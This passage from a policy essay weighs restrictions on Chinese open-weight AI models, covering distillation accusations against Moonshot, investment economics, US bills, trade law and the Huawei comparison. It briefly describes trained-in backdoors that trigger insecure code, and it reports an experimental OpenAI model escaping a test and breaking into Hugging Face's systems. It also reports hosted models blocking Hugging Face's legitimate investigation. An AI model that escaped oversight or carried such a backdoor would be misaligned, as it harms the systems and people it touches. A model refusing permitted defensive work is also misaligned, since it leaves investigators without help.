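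Stout then presents Ball with a dilemma. If customers keep paying for the best models, free ones do little harm to investment. If customers switch, they have judged that the best models aren't worth the extra price. The second conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Customers may switch because a competitor has copied an expensive model cheaply, even if the original was worth making. If the first company can't recover its costs, it may not make the next model, leaving the competitor with nothing to copy.

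The White House alleged that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable by distillation. Stout responds that AI companies should guard their own APIs, since they can see suspicious accounts and usage patterns long before a regulator can. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Better security would protect some of the company's investment without restricting what anyone may publish. It wouldn't stop competitors from learning by legitimate means, such as reading published research.

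Stout finds a complaint about trade more plausible than the warning about communism. If a state-backed company sells a product below cost to damage a foreign industry, the affected country can accuse it of dumping. But a company that uses low prices to drive out competitors normally needs to raise prices later to recoup its losses. Stout can't see how a company that gives its weights away would do that, because people could go on using the free model.

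This is persuasive for a model that is already public, but a Chinese company could charge more for its next one. Alibaba has already released a flagship model without its weights. The free models would still limit its prices, since customers would pay extra only for what the new model did better. The requirement that a company be able to recoup its losses also comes from predatory pricing law. Stout's own account of trade law indicates that a dumping complaint depends on underpricing and injury, so it wouldn't necessarily fail if the company couldn't recoup its losses.

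The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) records a similar exchange. Yann LeCun asked whether the same logic would make Linux and PyTorch, a free tool for building AI models, examples of dumping. The investor Haseeb Qureshi opposed government intervention but thought it mattered whether the Chinese state was encouraging companies to stay unprofitable. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much state support these companies receive, which can't be inferred from the price of their models.

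### What survives of the investment argument

Ball's argument holds up best on how long a company has to earn back its costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $10 billion to train a model and sells it for a year. It earns $2 billion a month after running costs until a free model matches it, and $0.25 billion a month from then on.

profit in billions of dollars = 2 × months ahead + 0.25 × (12 − months ahead) − 10

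The company makes $7 billion if an open model takes eight months to catch up, but only breaks even if it takes four, which leaves investors little reason to fund a successor. An 18-day shutdown while the company was ahead would cost it about $1.2 billion in earnings, so Ball could make much the same complaint about the government as about free competitors.

This supports a narrower claim than the one Ball made. Capital spending also pays for the data centres that run models, and cheap models can increase demand for those data centres. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, wrote on X that anything that lowers the cost of tokens will raise demand for running models, Big Technology reports. Most users of open models run them in data centres rather than on their own devices, so hosting companies may build more even if OpenAI and Anthropic spend less on training. Nvidia's revenue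 kept growing quickly after R1, though it might have grown faster without open competition.

Customers also continue to pay for the best models, as spending on OpenRouter shows. Strong open models have not ended investment in better ones, but they could reduce it if the gap in quality narrowed further or if customers needed the best model for fewer tasks.

Openness can also speed up frontier research, because open releases let everyone build on the same work. Zvi thinks this mattered historically, but suspects the lost profits would have a larger effect if governments forced companies to publish their leading models. Open weights therefore slow research only if the profits they remove would have advanced it more than the ideas they spread do.

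In Interconnects, Lambert accepts Ball's main economic point, that open models leave the leading companies with less profit to reinvest and make them less valuable to investors, which should slow the arrival of the most powerful systems. But he doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomes the delay because it would give society more time to deal with new capabilities, and he thinks cheaper models would spread the benefits and leave power less concentrated.

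Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, argued that using AI to solve problems is also a form of acceleration, according to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026). Ball conceded that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones, but maintained that they slow the development of better models. A libertarian who cares more about what people can do with AI than about how soon the next model arrives could accept Ball's economic argument and still prefer open weights.

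The Manhattan Institute's schedule might reduce the conflict by letting companies earn money from a new model before they had to publish a capable open one. But it would bind only American companies that accepted the bargain. If Moonshot published an equivalent model after four months, the high earnings would end then, even if the schedule allowed more time.

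## Whether competition with China justifies restricting Chinese models

If a country gains power when others build on its models, the United States has a reason both to publish its own and to keep Chinese ones out. Within days of DeepSeek-R1's release, some members of Congress saw a reason to keep Chinese models out. By December 2026 the government had banned DeepSeek from many of its own systems, but private companies could still use Chinese open-weight models freely.

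### From the Hawley bill to the distillation complaints

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025. It would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China. According to TechInformed (2025), the bill would have stopped Americans from downloading R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies.

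The bill would also have banned exports of AI technology to China. Since posting weights online can count as exporting them, the ban could have stopped Meta from publishing Llama. Senator Josh Hawley's office described the aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". But the bill could have ended the American open releases that McBride and Ball thought the country needed to compete. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill might damage America's technical dominance. It went to the Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

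Other early efforts focused on DeepSeek's own service. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The Department of Homeland Security later ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek off their systems, which became public in October 2026. The Pentagon's own list of Chinese military companies includes Alibaba and Baidu. NCUSCR's *U.S. Bars Foreign Access to New Anthropic Model* reports that the Pentagon had to stop contracting directly with listed companies in June 2026 and must stop buying their products through third parties in 2027.

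These rules left gaps. In September 2026 a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Officials had considered going further in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, says the Commerce Department considered adding DeepSeek and other Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Officials also drafted an executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. They paused these plans after colleagues objected to the likely effect on the market.

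By spring 2026, the complaint was increasingly about copying. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly collect the outputs of American models, and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them (The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). In June, he offered it as an amendment to a larger House bill, under the title *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

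### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, which the company had announced six days earlier. He added that Moonshot had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to the trade blacklist, Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen reported in *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded".

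Kratsios said the government had information to support the charge, but outsiders can't check it. The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June took it offline, and that access returned on 1 July. Unless Moonshot had some other access, it could have queried Fable for only about three weeks before it announced K3. That is enough time to collect many answers for the last stages of training, but too little for Fable to account for most of what went into a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot may also have used the earlier Claude models that Anthropic had accused it of copying.

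Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating options including sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites The New York Times. Axios's sources expected a less formal approach, close to what Ball had predicted, in which procurement rules, threats and public pressure would persuade American companies to drop the models.

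The startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies immediately objected in a letter on 22 July, saying that losing access to models available abroad would be a "tax on intelligence". According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the signatories cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. But the survey covered open-weight models in general, so it doesn't show how many companies would have lost a model they relied on.

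Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter from larger companies, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. Google, OpenAI and AMD joined later, and by August it had more than 40 signatories, according to CEPA.

The letter never mentions China. It defends open weights in general and asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", so a company could sign it and still want to keep Kimi out of the Pentagon. It treats distillation as an ordinary technique but calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, which leaves room for punishing Moonshot if Kratsios was right about it.

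OpenAI's signature was a surprise because The New York Times had reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. But a company can oppose a ban on open models while supporting penalties for distillation, as Amodei did. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may also have signed because it doesn't want the government deciding which models companies can offer. The company had needed to work "very closely" with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

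The administration then backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. CEPA reports that Lutnick was considering ways to encourage American laboratories to publish open models. It also reports that the government's new voluntary review of models before release covered only closed ones, so it applied to Kimi's American competitors but not to Kimi. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argued instead for mandatory safety testing of every model.

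The letter may not have been the main reason for the retreat. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and people in the industry didn't expect hard measures before then. In August, after the letter, Bessent also repeated his threat of sanctions.

### Congress and the disclosure plan

In early September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill was much milder than Hawley's approach, since Americans could still download any model they wanted. There is no sign that it has become law.

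The two House committees investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere published their report on 20 November. They had told DoorDash in July that they wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive uses along with stronger American alternatives, and their 12 recommendations follow that plan. The government would:

- ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts;
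- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems;
- stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them;
- start a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training.

Uren thought the last of these was the best idea in the report but found its account of specific security risks "a bit handwavy". The report says Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, but Uren pointed out that this could be true of any AI system.

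The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee had stronger evidence about misuse. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind". But Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber capability, so the finding mostly confirms that estimate.

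The committees also described an attack on several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October, in which the hacker reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. Both examples are good reasons to strengthen banks' defences, but as Amodei had argued in July, limits on American businesses would not stop such attackers.

In November, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Straits Times that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had also discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

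Disclosure would help customers who object to Chinese AI on principle, but they would learn little about safety from it. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers could post the same notice as one that sends customers' messages to Hangzhou. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) objects that labels would mean little without thorough public evaluations of the models.

Public pressure may already be working. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The company also had a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops its own Grok models.

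The November elections make the next steps uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. The Republicans who led the investigation will therefore lose their chairmanships in January, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse. House leaders of both parties support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, so tighter controls on chips look more likely than new limits on models. Democrats' oversight plans include Nvidia and the administration's chip policy.

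| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on importing Chinese AI | Hawley's bill has not become law |
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | In force |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommended by the House committees |
| Entity List | Includes Zhipu; officials have threatened to add Moonshot |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened, but not imposed |
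| Compulsory disclosure | Under discussion |
| Support for American open models | Bill advanced in September; committees want a national initiative |

### Four harms and their remedies

Supporters of restriction often list several dangers together, but a measure that deals with one may do nothing about another.

| Alleged harm | Does running the model on American servers prevent it? | Most direct remedy |
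|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Yes | Restrict Chinese apps and APIs |
| Hidden behaviour in the weights | No | Test models and keep them out of sensitive systems |
| Dependence on a rival | Partly | Develop American alternatives |
| Copying of American models | No | Secure APIs and penalise the copier |

The risk to data depends on who runs the server. DeepSeek, which must obey Chinese law, receives whatever people type into its app, but nothing from those who run its models on their own computers. When the House inquiry began, John Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could hand over data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere (Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). They could do this only if the American companies sent them data. Restricting Chinese APIs would solve this problem, and banning the weights as well would add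 very little.

Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with because it comes with the weights. Just Security cites CrowdStrike research that found DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. For example, a 10% rate of such flaws would rise to as much as 15%.

This doesn't show that DeepSeek planted the flaws, which could be an accidental effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects. A company can also catch many of them by checking the code, as it should with any model. CrowdStrike itself signed the July letter defending open weights.

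A deliberate backdoor would be more dangerous. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it saw a particular phrase and then, for example, write code that lets an intruder in. War on the Rocks, a national-security site, says such triggers are extremely difficult to find if testers don't know what to look for. DoorDash told the House committees that it checks model files for tampering, accepts only secure file formats and treats all model output as untrusted. The file checks can catch changes made after release, but not behaviour the developer trained into the original. Treating the output as untrusted offers some protection against both.

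A Just Security article calls for CAISI to test Chinese models regularly, and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation. Its author, who formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but that the results then "languished internally for months". Cloud providers currently give businesses little help with evaluating Chinese models. Microsoft is the only major provider to say publicly that it specifically tested one, and it now tells customers in its documentation to evaluate such models themselves.

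Testing would reveal weak safeguards and political bias, but it can't prove that a model has no backdoor. It is therefore reasonable to exclude a rival country's models from systems that control a power grid, even without proof that they are unsafe. A backdoor would do much less harm at a company that uses Qwen to summarise restaurant reviews.

The House committees have good evidence that China wants foreign users to depend on its AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But developers abandoned Llama within months, so it isn't clear that open models create much dependence.

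Companies become more dependent on a model's developer when they need its permission. Just Security notes that anyone who hosts Kimi K3 for others and has revenue above $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. American alternatives would reduce this dependence by giving companies another choice. A sudden ban would force all of them to stop using Chinese models at once, which is the disruption that people worried about dependence want to avoid.

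The size of that cost is disputed. Tom's Hardware compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.87 per million output tokens, with Claude Fable 5, at $50. At those prices, a company that generates 10 billion tokens a month would pay $8,700 for V4 Pro and $500,000 for Fable 5. But few companies would replace a cheap model with the most expensive American one. CAISI found that GPT-5.4 mini cost less than V4 Pro on some tasks, and Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI publish open models. A ban would therefore probably hurt most of these companies less than the startups' letter implied, though anyone who had fine-tuned Qwen would have to repeat that work with another model.

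The response to copying should target the company that did it. A dentist who uses Kimi to schedule appointments had no part in any theft from Anthropic. The government can prosecute fraud, enforce its chip controls and sanction Moonshot, and Anthropic can make its API harder to exploit. The House committees also found that American data-labelling companies supply training data to Chinese AI developers. The government could regulate those companies far more easily than downloads.

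There is one good reason to restrict hosting as well. If Moonshot earns money when American cloud companies offer K3, those companies are rewarding it for any copying it did. That argument applies much less to a model like R1, whose licence lets anyone host it without paying DeepSeek.

### What the law allows

Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it. A person in Ohio who downloads Kimi is importing it, so the list doesn't apply. Stout adds that freely published software generally falls outside the export regulations.

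Zhipu's experience shows that the Entity List does little to stop a model from spreading. The Commerce Department added the company to the list in January 2025. Seventeen months later Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, has used in its products. A listing may still make it harder for a developer to buy chips and other American technology, and it can deter cautious customers. Some have reason to be careful, because an engineer who pastes export-controlled designs into a chatbot run by a listed company may be exporting them illegally.

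Sanctions go further because they can stop Americans from doing business with a company at all. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American cloud provider could no longer sign the agreement it needs to host K3. Sanctions would have less effect on GLM-5.2 because its MIT licence requires no such agreement. Washington therefore gains some power over Chinese developers as they start charging for their models.

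To ban the files themselves, the president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions. Congress later exempted "informational materials" from the act so that presidents couldn't use it to block foreign books or films. Courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and Stout expects a ban on a free model file to face the same objection.

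The free-speech objection might not succeed, since people use weights as a tool and don't read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

The government has a better chance if it regulates services. Just Security suggests using the Commerce Department's programme for protecting information technology supply chains. The department used it in June 2024 to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence. In January 2025 it used the programme to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. A similar rule could stop American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. This programme also rests on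 the 1977 act, so a company could still raise the exemption in court, but a hosting contract looks much less like a publication than a model file does.

The exemption limits the president but not Congress, which could pass its own ban, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law because of the Chinese government's potential access to Americans' data. A ban on weights would lack that justification, since a downloaded model doesn't send its developer any data.

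Any of these laws would be difficult to enforce. A company can run a downloaded model on computers with no internet connection, and after enough fine-tuning and merging it may be hard to say whether the result is still Chinese. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Procurement rules avoid much of this difficulty because the government can require contractors to disclose which models they use and cancel their contracts if they lie.

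### The Huawei comparison

Supporters of restriction often compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House committees see the same pattern in AI and want Washington to act sooner. They think the problem could be worse with AI, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products without anyone knowing where it came from.

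The comparison supports a serious argument for acting early. Removing a technology gets more expensive as it spreads, and American companies have adopted Chinese models quickly. A backdoor might stay hidden until someone used it. CNAS (2026), which the Just Security article draws on, says that officials should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. If good American alternatives exist, the government gives up little by keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems now and avoids an expensive replacement later.

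But telecoms equipment gives its manufacturer ongoing access that downloaded weights don't. A phone network needs software updates and repairs for years, so the supplier keeps a connection to it after the sale. Kaspersky's antivirus software also had deep access to customers' computers and received regular updates from the company. Moonshot can't update, inspect or switch off a copy of Kimi running in a data centre in Virginia. It could exploit that copy only through behaviour it had trained into the model before release, and only if the model had access to something valuable.

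Replacing a model is also usually easier than replacing equipment on thousands of rural towers. The House committees say it can still take months of work, which is a burden for a company that has built a product around one model. The committees also worry that models are easy to copy and rename, but this makes them a poor target for a ban. Customs officers can't stop a file that thousands of people already have, as they could a shipment of Huawei antennas.

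Sharma (2026) applies the comparison more carefully in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, arguing that China gives the weights away and sells the technology around them, so that users come to depend on China. That describes foreign customers who rent a complete package from a Chinese cloud company, but not an American company that runs Qwen on Amazon's servers.

Opponents of a ban have their best example in a July 2026 incident, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but they blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers instead. An Atlantic Council piece uses this to argue that the government should regulate "conduct, not code". Its author is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but the example is still a good one, because a ban would have denied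 Hugging Face a useful tool that criminals abroad could have kept using.

An American open model might have done the same job, so the incident doesn't prove that defenders need Chinese ones. But it suggests that officials should make sure good substitutes exist before they restrict Chinese models outside government and critical infrastructure.

A ban inside the United States would also have little effect on which models the rest of the world builds on, which was the original worry in the competition argument. A programmer in Jakarta could download Qwen just as easily after an American ban. Just Security, which favours some restrictions, warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allied governments. Such a ban might even help China if those governments concluded that Washington had imposed it because American companies couldn't compete with Chinese models.
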